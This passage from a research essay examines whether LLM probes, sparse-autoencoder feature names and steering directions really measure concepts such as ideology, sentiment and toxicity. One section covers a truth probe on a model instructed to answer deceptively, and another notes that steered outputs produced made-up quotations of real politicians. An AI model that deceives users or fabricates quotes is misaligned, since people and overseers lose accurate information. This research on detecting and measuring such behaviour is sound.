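| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
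| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

The occupation probes had an AUROC of about 0.998, so a researcher choosing by accuracy could easily have picked one that was four times as sensitive to gender as another. For some restaurant probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score more than 80% of the way to the other class.

Higher accuracy also did not reliably come with lower sensitivity. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews in Gemma to +0.38 for occupations in the same model. Checking that a score responds to the target doesn't establish that its sensitivity is low either. All the near-best restaurant probes responded strongly to edits of the service opinion, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, but their food sensitivity ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

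In the product reviews, the sentiment probes' sensitivity came from correlations in their training sample, whether or not those correlations exist in ordinary reviews. Negation occurs in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones, whereas first-person wording is about equally common in both. Yet when Klein imposed the same 90% correlation on negation and first-person wording, first-person wording had the larger effect, with a median CF_N of 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

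Training without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect. The net shift among near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for occupations and both kinds of product-review edit, though it still reached 0.28 for some restaurant probes in Qwen.

The checking of the edits is the weakest part of the evidence. One of the two judges was also the model that wrote the biography and product-review edits, and agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate. Two further models labeled between 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong. On the restaurant reviews, which have human labels, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83% before filtering. The ranking of the probes stayed much the same whichever judge's decisions Klein used, so bad edits probably don't explain the differences between probes.

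### Toxicity and the groups a comment mentions

In an appendix, Klein tested probes for toxicity, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. He replaced words for these groups with "Christian" or "straight", and in other comments replaced "Christian" with "Muslim". After training with a 90% correlation between the two, these swaps moved the toxicity scores of near-best probes by 0.24 to 0.45 of the gap in Qwen and 0.30 to 0.50 in Gemma. All of these probes scored below 0.5 on the conflict test, so they tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group. With balanced training, the net shift was at most about 0.08.

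However, both judges accepted only 13% of the swaps away from Muslims and LGBTQ people and 29% of those from Christians to Muslims. The usual reason for rejecting a swap was that changing the group also changed the comment's claim. For example, if a commenter complains that a baker "discriminated against the gay couple", replacing "gay" with "straight" makes the comment about a different event. One judge thought the toxicity itself had changed in 55% of the swaps away from Muslims and LGBTQ people, while the other thought it had not changed in any of them, which suggests that even the meaning of "toxicity" was unclear.

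### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the oldest of the common controls in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to find out whether a probe reads grammar from a model's activations or learns the grammar task itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word.

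"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones. A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels.

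Later work disputed this interpretation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objects that a control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the task is unlike real language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* found that its own method got 74.48% of the random tags right. This made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. Activations identify the word, and the random tag depends only on the word.

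A control task can't show whether a probe detects the intended concept or a correlated attribute. An "ideology" probe that detects only party affiliation would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. The shuffled scores that Kim and colleagues used as a baseline have the same limitation.

Shuffling the real labels within groups is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* trains probes to predict whether transferring an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels.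 All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For Congress, the equivalent would be to shuffle the DW-NOMINATE scores within each party. A probe that detects only party would do equally well on the shuffled scores. A probe that did better on the real scores would be detecting some difference among members of the same party, though not necessarily ideology.

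### Balancing the data and erasing the nuisance

Balancing keeps the correlation between the target T and the nuisance N out of the training data. A researcher labels each text for both and samples equally from the four combinations, so that the nuisance cancels out of the difference of means. Each additional yes-or-no nuisance doubles the number of combinations. One target and five nuisances give 64, and 2,000 texts would provide about 31 for each. Some combinations, such as Republican speeches in favour of higher taxes, may be too rare to fill.

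Accuracy also tends to fall, because the probe can no longer use the nuisance. When Klein removed the correlation from both the training and the test data, the best AUROC in Qwen dropped from 0.966 to 0.924 for restaurant service and from 0.932 to 0.829 for toxicity. The lower figures are better estimates of how well these probes can detect the target.

Balancing can fail even for a nuisance the researcher has named. Suppose good service adds (1, 0) to the activations and good food adds (0.7, 0.7). With balanced data, the difference of means is (1, 0), so changing the service opinion moves the score by 1, but changing the food opinion still moves it by 0.7. A trained probe can learn the weights (1, −1), which cancel the effect of food, but it may not cancel it completely. In the real restaurant data, the service and food directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

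Small net shifts can also hide changes in individual texts. After balanced training in Qwen, food edits moved the service score by a median of 0.07 of the gap when increases and decreases could cancel, but by 0.25 when Klein ignored the sign. Placebo edits moved it by 0.06, but they changed less of the text than the food edits did, so part of this difference may reflect the amount of rewriting.

*Concept erasure* removes the nuisance from the activations. If n is the nuisance direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each vector h with

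h′ = h − (h·n)n

and trains the probe on the result. In the example with food and service, this turns the service vector (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), and a food edit no longer changes anything. The service vector also shrinks to 71% of its length, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise. In general, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length remains, where c is the cosine between the two directions. Cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 would leave between 76% and 56%.

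The result depends on finding the right nuisance direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, warn that probes trained on correlated data can rely on the correlate, and a direction meant for erasure can have the same fault. Suppose the target adds (2, 0), the nuisance adds (0, 3), and the two are both present or both absent in 90% of texts. The average difference between texts with and without the nuisance is (1.6, 3), which includes part of the target. Erasing this direction would damage the target and leave some of the nuisance behind. Klein avoids this by comparing only texts with the same target label, which gives (0, 3).

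In one comparison after training with a 90% correlation, erasure lowered gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 in Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.07 in Gemma, with almost no loss of AUROC. For the restaurant reviews, sensitivity fell from 0.83 to 0.34 in Qwen and from 0.63 to 0.14 in Gemma. The remaining sensitivity suggests that an actual edit changes the activations in ways that one average direction doesn't capture. For toxicity in Qwen, erasure lowered CF_N only from 0.40 to 0.28 and lowered AUROC by 0.049.

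A related method makes several concept directions perpendicular to each other. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) uses it to try to isolate the effect of each of several variables, such as gender and age, on Llama 3.1 8B's decisions in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. But if two directions overlap, the researcher has to assign the shared part to one of them or discard it, and can't tell from the activations which choice fits the concepts.

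### Edits and cross-concept tests

Counterfactual edits are the most direct of these controls, because they measure how much the score changes when the nuisance changes in an actual text. They take work to write and check, but their main weakness is that they cover only the nuisances someone thought to edit and the texts in which the edit makes sense. The accepted edits may therefore be an easy subset.

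Using the conflict test to choose among probes takes less work, since it requires nuisance labels but no edits. In Klein's experiments, choosing by this test instead of by accuracy lowered gender sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 in Qwen and from 0.24 to 0.14 in Gemma, and reduced AUROC by at most 0.002. When probes with the nuisance erased were also available, the test always selected one of them, and sensitivity fell to 0.03 in Qwen and 0.02 in Gemma.

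Li and colleagues propose using edits to correct the score as well. In their *counterfactual neutralisation*, a language model rewrites a text to remove the target while keeping everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. With the score T + 0.5N, a text that has both attributes gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and a text with only the target gets 1 − 0 = 1, so the nuisance cancels. The rewriting model must correctly identify which parts of a text express the concept. If the target is ideology and the model removes only views on economic policy, views on immigration will remain in the rewritten text, and the subtraction will cancel their contribution to the score. Li and colleagues do not try the method in their worked example.

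Cross-concept tests check each probe against several known concepts at once. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, so they could control how often, for example, positive sentiment coincided with science as the subject. They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each probe recognised its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others. When two concepts were correlated in training, the probes performed well until the correlation reached about 0.5, then deteriorated.

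A feature that seems to detect only sentiment can't be assumed to alter only sentiment. In the same paper, Mueller and colleagues steered with the sparse-autoencoder feature most correlated with a concept, and other concepts often changed too. On average, the target changed only 0.25 to 0.84 times as much as the other concepts' values combined. But there were seven to nine of those values, and with eight, a ratio of 0.25 means that the target changed twice as much as the average other value.

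These tests cover only the concepts labeled in the dataset. Generated sentences with four labels make exact comparisons possible, but a probe could pass every test and still respond to dialect or formality. Political speeches also have many more attributes than the generated sentences.

### A standard for reporting

Li and colleagues combine many of these checks in a *Construct Validity Protocol*, which applies to probes as well as to embeddings. Researchers begin by defining the concept and listing the likely nuisances. They then design the measure to reduce the influence of those nuisances, and finally report up to five kinds of evidence:

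- stability under small changes in the procedure
- agreement with an independent measure
- discriminant evidence and added predictive value
- separation of examples that experts agree are high or low
- prediction of outcomes that theory links to the concept

Li and colleagues consider stability and discriminant evidence the minimum. To get discriminant evidence, a researcher first predicts the score from nuisances alone, such as topic, length and style. If the prediction is very accurate, the score may be a proxy for them. The researcher then checks whether adding the score to the nuisances improves the prediction of human labels for the concept. Li and colleagues also recommend a negative control outcome, which the concept should not predict. For example, if an "ideology" score predicts the month in which a speech was typed up, something is probably wrong with the data.

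An audit used similar criteria to assess 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts. Eleven papers reported solid evidence of reliability, and one reported solid evidence of agreement with an independent measure. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity, although 11 had partial evidence. The audit was based only on what the papers reported, so some researchers may have done checks they didn't mention. It also covers computational measures of text in general rather than probes specifically.

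The regression on nuisances shows that a score and a nuisance overlap, but not whether the score is picking up the nuisance or the nuisance measure is picking up the concept. Li and colleagues applied it to a score for gratitude in short comments. Features based on word frequencies, which they treated as a measure of topic, explained 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style explained only 2%. By their standard, the 78% is a warning sign. But the highest-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", and the word "thanks" is how people usually express gratitude, rather than an unrelated topic that happens to accompany it.

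### When the correlate belongs to the concept

Holding "thanks" fixed would remove most of the evidence for gratitude from a text. But people also use the word without being grateful, and the score mistakenly rated a sarcastic "thank you" followed by an insult as grateful. The score should rise when the word appears, but less when the context contradicts it.

Negation raises the same difficulty for sentiment. In Klein's balanced data, removing a negation tended to lower a review's sentiment score slightly, by about 0.06 to 0.07 of the gap. He suggests that the edits made the opinions harsher, as when "not good" becomes "bad". A sentiment probe that detects this difference is working correctly, even though the test counts the change as sensitivity to a nuisance.

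Whether an attribute is a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske point out that a tendency to agree with any statement is an error for one tester and a trait for another who studies that tendency. They also rearranged Thorndike's data to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social or abstract content as the method. The same correlations then showed some validity for comprehension and vocabulary, whereas they had shown none for social intelligence in the original arrangement. Marsh and colleagues therefore recommend analysing traits and methods in the same way, without assuming that either is noise.

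When "As a Republican, I support a higher minimum wage" becomes "As a Democrat, I support a higher minimum wage", a score for policy positions should stay the same and a score for party identity should change a lot. If ideology means the speaker's general outlook, a moderate change in an ideology score is reasonable, because the party label is evidence about views that the sentence doesn't mention.

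In the last case, researchers should judge CF_N against human ratings rather than against zero. They could show both versions to coders who have the full definition, with each coder seeing only one version of any statement. If the label shifts the coders' ratings by 10% of the gap between typical liberal and conservative statements, the probe's score should also shift by about 10%. A shift of 60% would mean that the probe relies on the label far more than the definition justifies. Coders may also overreact to party labels, so their ratings are a reasonable guide only if the definition specifies how to treat such labels.

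Comparing politicians within each party holds party fixed without any edits, but it can make a good probe look poor. Suppose party accounts for 90% of the variance in ideology, roughly as it may for DW-NOMINATE scores, and a probe measures ideology itself with random error whose variance equals the remaining 10%. The probe's correlation with ideology is 0.95 across all politicians but only 0.71 within each party, because ideology varies less within a party while the error stays the same. We should therefore expect a lower correlation within parties, but one close to zero would suggest that the probe detects little besides party.

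Some combinations of a concept and its correlates may not exist. If every conservative in the data is a Republican and every liberal a Democrat, no statistical method can separate ideology from party without further assumptions. Researchers can write statements to supply the missing cases, such as one by a Democrat who wants lower taxes and less regulation, although a probe may treat these differently from real speeches. Without such cases, a researcher can claim only to measure the combination, under a name such as "partisan-ideological position".

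## Naming features and testing names by steering

The contrasting examples used to build a probe at least show what the researcher meant by its label. Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features only after training, so those names aren't based on a prior definition or set of negative examples.

To name a feature, researchers usually run a large collection of texts through the model, record how active the feature is at each word, and read the passages where it is most active. A person or another language model then describes what those passages have in common. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) automated most of this work for features related to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each candidate feature, they searched 50,000 random web documents, extracted the 64 tokens on either side of each activation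 peak, and asked GPT-5.1 for a description, which people then checked. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some of the "care" features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

Yu and colleagues treat these descriptions as readable summaries and rely on steering for their main evidence. Their caution is sensible because the strongest activations are an extreme sample. They show little about texts that activate a feature weakly, and nothing about texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

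### Counting a name's errors

Two proportions measure how well a name fits a feature. *Precision* is the share of texts activating the feature that fit its name. *Recall* is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature. Suppose 400 of 10,000 tweets attack President Biden, and a feature named "attacks on Biden" is active on 250 tweets.

| Tweets counted as detected | Number | Attacks on Biden | Precision | Recall |
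|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 strongest activations | 30 | 30 | 100% | 7.5% |
| The 100 strongest activations | 100 | 90 | 90% | 22.5% |
| Every activation above zero | 250 | 150 | 60% | 37.5% |

The feature's top thirty tweets all fit its name, but as a detector it misses 250 of the 400 attacks and raises 100 false alarms.

To estimate precision, a researcher can read a random sample of the tweets that activate the feature, drawn from every activation strength. Estimating recall takes more work because the missed attacks are scattered among the 9,750 tweets that don't activate the feature, and she would have to read about 390 of those to find ten. Searching for keywords is quicker, but it misses attacks that use other words. Recall can also be low even when the model represents the concept, because the autoencoder may have learned one feature for attacks on Biden's border policy and another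 for attacks on his spending.

A description can also be tested by using it to predict when the feature activates. Someone who has seen only the description sorts new texts into those that should activate the feature and those that should not. If "attacks on Biden" and "Republican complaints" predict the activations equally well, the evidence does not favour the narrower name.

### Five "policy" features in Llama 3.1 8B

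Tam trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer-18 activations of the congressional tweets she had used for her partisan probe. It has 32,768 features and allows only 64 to be active at once. In her earlier versions, which lacked this limit, an average tweet activated more than 27,000 features. She then trained a second probe to predict party from the features, ranked them by weight size, and read the thirty tweets that most activated each top-ranked feature. Five of these features seemed to have recognisable political content.

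| Feature | Tam's description | Party of the top 30 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on Biden | 30 Republican |
| 19268 | Progressive legislative advocacy | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 12677 | Social justice, abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |

The right-hand column supports the names less than it seems to. Tam selected these features because they help to separate the parties, so lopsided counts are unsurprising whatever the tweets are about. The counts also don't show whether the tweets concern crime, Biden or something else that Republicans often discuss.

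The descriptions also vary between her two papers. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes feature 9036 as rhetoric against the administration, centred on the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and feature 19268 as concerned with voting rights and democracy. The tweets run from September 2016 to February 2023, so they include years of Democratic attacks on the Trump administration. Some of those attacks should activate 9036, at least weakly, if it responds to attacks on any administration, but not if it responds only to attacks on Biden.

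Feature 12677 shows how a name can fit the top examples but fail elsewhere. When Tam ran her 84 test prompts through the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, this feature was active on six. Three concerned abortion, the American Civil Liberties Union and Planned Parenthood, and the others concerned a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Even if all three political prompts count as social justice, the precision is only 50%. Six prompts are too few for a firm estimate, and the autoencoder learned its features from the Instruct model, so the features may mean something different in the base model.

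All five features were inactive on all 84 prompts in the Instruct model. Tam takes this as part of her evidence that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behavioural norms, disconnects partisan structure from the model's output. But the features activate in the Instruct model when it processes tweets, which is how she found them. A prompt such as "Abortion access in America should be" contains no attack on Biden, so a feature accurately named for such attacks should be inactive on it.

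Tam also stresses that the features were at zero rather than merely weakened. But her autoencoder keeps the 64 strongest features and sets all the others to exactly zero, so a weakened feature could also appear as zero. The five features, out of 32,768, also may not cover much of the model's information about policy. A better test would give both models new political tweets as well as prompts, and compare the features' values before the autoencoder discards the weaker ones.

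Tam's interpretation of another feature is more convincing. Feature 32143 contributed most to the partisan score on 83 of the 84 prompts, and 18 of its 20 top tweets came from Republicans. The tweets covered topics from Hamas to civil rights, but they shared numbered points, cited sources and formal language. She therefore named the feature after this style, not the writers' party.

### What steering can add

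In steering, an experimenter replaces the activations h during generation with

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If h is (3, 2), v is (1, 0) and α is 2, the later layers receive (5, 2) instead of h. A negative α pushes the other way. The experimenter can also remove the direction with the subtraction used in concept erasure, a step called *ablation*.

If steering along a direction changes the output, the model can respond to that direction, which decodability alone can't establish. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states formally that a property can be readable from a representation even though intervening on it leaves the output unchanged. For example, suppose the first entry of the activations records a speaker's ideology, but the rest of the network uses only the second. A probe can read ideology perfectly from the first entry, but changing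 that entry doesn't change the output.

A direction can also change a model's output in the expected way without measuring the concept. Suppose the output's conservative slant equals h₁ + h₂, where h₁ is ideology and h₂ is Republican vocabulary. Adding 2 to either entry raises the slant by 2, so the direction (0, 1) steers as well as (1, 0). But using (0, 1) to score texts ranks them only by vocabulary.

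The effect of steering has to appear in the text the model writes, because adding αv changes the probe's score w·h by α(w·v) whatever the model does next. This is why Tam reports identical score shifts in the base and Instruct models. Those shifts do not show that the added vector means the same thing in both models.

In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic tested how steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet affected the model's social biases. Moderate steering could change these biases without much loss of ability, but some features also changed biases unrelated to their names. Mueller and colleagues later found the same problem in small models, where steering with the feature most correlated with one concept often changed other concepts too.

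### Steering political slant

Kim and colleagues steered their three models by adding the probe directions to the most predictive attention heads. They used GPT-4o to rate the slant of the resulting text, after comparing its ratings with those of ten people. The correlations between steering strength and slant ranged from 0.38 to 0.61. Gurgurov and colleagues applied the same general method to 256 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and the English Political Compass results moved in the intended direction under all eleven wordings.

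These experiments are good evidence that the directions can influence political output. They don't show whether the directions represent ideology or party, because a model that imitates a typical Republican will also sound more conservative.

In a harder test, Zhang checked whether the same kind of direction has sensible effects on other tasks. He had GPT-4o-mini write 240 policy statements in the names of 40 members of Congress, then asked three steered models whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the average answer for different numbers of steered heads.

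| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

A negative correlation means that pushing the model to the left made it call more statements conservative. Llama-2 behaved this way throughout, much as a left-wing reader might find ordinary statements right-wing. Llama-3.1 mostly did the reverse and called more statements liberal when pushed to the left. Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1 does not separate its own position from its perception of bias. Pushing the model to the left may also simply make it more likely to produce the word "liberal". Under either explanation, a single label such as "the model's ideology" does not describe the direction's effect in both models.

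Each correlation is calculated from only seven averages, one for each steering strength, so its absolute value has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level. The sign changes within Llama-3.1 and Qwen could therefore be chance, but the contrast between Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 is less likely to be. According to the paper, liberal answers were coded as +2 and conservative ones as −2, which would give Llama-2 positive correlations. Either the coding or the explanation of the signs must be reversed, but the two models differ in either case.

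Steering transferred less well to simulated votes between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang concludes that the models represent political ideology in several partly separate structures. The voting prompts may also have left steering little room to change the votes, because they told the model to answer "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". A prompt that describes an undecided voter would be a fairer test.

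### Steering with Tam's probe and features

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with her partisan probe direction on 150 political prompts. The steering vectors were 15% to 30% as long as the activations. Steering right produced text that called Medicare for All a nightmare for taxpayers, while steering left produced text that praised the policy as fair. The outputs also included made-up quotations attributed to real politicians and commentators.

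In some examples, steering produced text that leaned the opposite way from what was intended. With a rightward push, the model cited medical associations that opposed repeal in a sentence about repealing Obamacare, and defended the legality of a larger court in a sentence about enlarging the Supreme Court. Removing the direction did not always make the text neutral either, since the model then described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one dimension or re-emerge in later layers.

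She nevertheless argues that the close match between the direction and its effects shows that it captures a real feature of the model's computation. That is a reasonable claim about what the model uses, but it doesn't establish that the direction measures only partisanship, because a direction that mixes party with style could produce the same examples. For instance, when asked where to live, the model suggested Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. The direction may represent a broad stereotype of each party's supporters.

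For *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered both versions of the model with five individual features, at strengths from −6 to 6, on 12 prompts. Two were "policy" features and three were "register" features, which she associated with style. Without steering, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government a good idea. When she pushed it along feature 9036, which supposedly represents attacks on Biden, it called them a joke. The published excerpt doesn't mention Biden, so the name "Republican opposition" would fit just as well.

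Her example for feature 19268 is even weaker. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" both with and without steering. The steered version added an argument about the Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal funding for abortion, but took the same political position.

The distinction between policy and style also depends on the names. Tam classifies feature 25717 as register, although she describes it in terms of energy, taxes and spending. At full strength, it shifts the partisan score by 1.29, about as much as the policy feature 19268 does (1.28 in the opposite direction). Blind ratings of the text produced by all five features would test this classification.

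The Instruct model kept giving balanced answers when Tam steered it with the policy features. She concludes that alignment training has cut the causal path from these features to the output. But the same model changed its political stance when she steered it with the whole probe direction in an earlier experiment. The two papers express steering strength in different units, so it is unclear whether these features have little effect on the Instruct model or the steering was weaker.

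### Steering moral judgments

Yu and colleagues' results are in tension with Tam's. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that moral directions had a larger average effect in the Instruct version (slope 1.42) than in the base version (0.41). They measured answers to a moral questionnaire, while Tam looked at open-ended text, where the Instruct model can avoid taking a side. The concepts and doses also differ. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that aligned models generally resist steering.

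Yu and colleagues computed their directions from about 200 short scenarios for each of the five moral concerns, which Moral Foundations Theory calls foundations. They then measured the model's expected rating on the MFQ-2, a moral foundations questionnaire, using the probabilities the model gave to each answer. Across 14 models and five foundations, 68 of the 70 combinations met their standard, which required a positive and significant slope and a straight line that explained at least 90% of the variation.

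Even a meaningless direction could meet this standard. An expected rating usually changes smoothly with steering strength, so a small enough push along almost any direction will give a nearly straight line. Yu and colleagues also chose the layer for each combination by its response to steering. If a meaningless direction had an even chance of a positive slope at each of ten independent layers, at least one slope would be positive 99.9% of the time. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. The proper comparison is with random directions whose layers are chosen in the same way.

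The standard also considers only the target foundation, so a direction that made the model agree with every moral statement would raise the model's fairness score and pass. In addition, recent versions of Moral Foundations Theory divide fairness into equality and proportionality, which can conflict, so a researcher needs to know which of them changed.

More persuasive evidence comes from outcomes outside the questionnaire. Steering also shifted the models' answers about personal values and political ideology in the directions that moral psychology predicts. In people, for example, concern with loyalty, authority and sanctity goes with conservatism. This is evidence from a nomological network, and a general tendency to agree would not readily explain it. But the ideology measure was a single question.

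Yu and colleagues then steered with groups of ten sparse-autoencoder features. In 17 of 20 cases, the group had at least as large an effect as the full direction. But they had chosen the ten features because each pointed in a similar direction to the full one. If ten features each have a cosine of 0.3 with a direction and are otherwise unrelated, their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with it. Steering with the group therefore partly repeats the earlier experiment. Showing that each feature deserves its own name would require steering with them one at a time.

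### When reading and driving come apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that a probe uses with the features that affect a model's answers. They used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and a probe that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, then had it judge statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements.

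They ranked the sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each one points along the probe direction, and again by how much a tiny change in the feature would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in probe score |
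|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect of a tiny change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe direction moved the probe's score more than three times as much as the features high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The model still replied "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from broken output. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, even though its closest features are a poor guide to which parts of it do so.

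The paper mainly compares up to 27% for larger sets of shared features with 6% for features that only the probe uses. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. This second comparison is fairer because the shared features are selected partly by their influence on the answers. The results come from one model, one layer and one task.

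The changed answers do not clearly support the name "truth". In a test with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True". This imbalance is partly because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements. But the removal also changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%). Features that represent truth could cause this pattern, but so could features that only make the model more likely to say "True".

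Adding a direction shows whether the model can respond to it, even if the direction is rarely active in ordinary use, while removing it shows whether the model was relying on it for the texts in the test. This difference may help explain why features chosen only by their direction steered well for Yu and colleagues but had little effect when Tiwari and colleagues removed them.

The results of a failed steering experiment also need careful interpretation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly, but weak steering along its direction had no consistent effect. In one condition, the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of the strengths tested. It had also given none without steering, so this test could have detected an increase in truthfulness but not a decrease.

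Steering effects also vary between prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama-2-7b-chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between the positive and negative training examples pointed the same way. The average effect can be positive even when steering fails on many prompts. For example, if steering moves 60 answers by 2 points in the intended direction and 40 answers by 1 point in the opposite direction, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

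Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting directions differed but performed about equally well, and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Researchers therefore can't use good steering to identify one direction as the correct measure of a concept. Two equally effective directions might still rank a set of texts differently, and researchers would need the tests of validity to choose between them.

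### Validating the outcome and ruling out other explanations

The rating of a steered text is also a measurement. If steering only replaces "inheritance tax" with "death tax", GPT-4o may rate the new version as more conservative even though its policy position is the same. Agreement with human raters on ordinary text doesn't show that GPT-4o rates steered text accurately, because steered text can be repetitive or strange. Zhang found that steering models to the right often made their rewritten statements less fluent. Human raters should therefore rate steered texts too, without knowing which way the model was steered.

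Several controls make a steering test more informative.

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length, with the layer and strength chosen in the same way | Whether any push of this size would have an effect |
| Directions for party vocabulary, anger or formality | Whether a nuisance explains the change |
| Ratings of other traits, fluency and general ability | Whether the effect is specific to the concept |
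| Several strengths in both directions, from a starting point with room to move | Whether the dose was too weak or the outcome was at its limit |
| Removal as well as addition | Whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary use |
| New prompts, with the share that moved the wrong way | Whether the average hides failures |
| A written instruction that asks for the same change | How large the effect is compared with ordinary prompting |

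*Lagged Coupling* (2026) includes the first control in its definition of "causal": an edit qualifies only if it changes the answer by more than a band of matched null results. For every negative result, it also reports the smallest effect the test could detect. For the last control, *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares steering with a persona description in the prompt, using the same questionnaire and baseline for both. This comparison is useful because prompts can also easily change a model's political answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) cite this sensitivity to prompts as a reason to doubt that such answers reflect a coherent ideology.

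Tam's feature 9036 would be a good candidate for testing a name by steering. A researcher could use it to steer the base model on unfinished sentences about Biden, the Trump administration, Republican tax policy and a disappointing restaurant. If the feature represents attacks on Biden, only the completions about him should become much more hostile. If it represents attacks on whoever is in government, the completions about the Trump administration should as well. If it represents Republican opposition in general, the model should praise Republican tax policy. If it represents anger, the restaurant completions should also become more hostile.

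She should compare these results with the feature's activations on existing texts of the same four kinds. Suppose the feature activates only on attacks on Biden, but steering with it makes every sentence angrier. "Attacks on Biden" would fairly describe what the feature detects, and she should report separately that steering with it makes the output angrier.

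## What a validated score would permit in oversight

A researcher who shows that a feature detects attacks on Biden still has to decide whether its score is good enough for sorting tweets, comparing two models or blocking a reply. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed a way to make this decision. The researcher first writes an *interpretive argument*, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a conclusion or an action. She then builds a *validity argument*, which evaluates that chain. Kane complained that professional guidelines called for many kinds of evidence without helping testers choose among them, so testers could collect whatever was easiest. In his approach, they start by checking the most doubtful assumptions.

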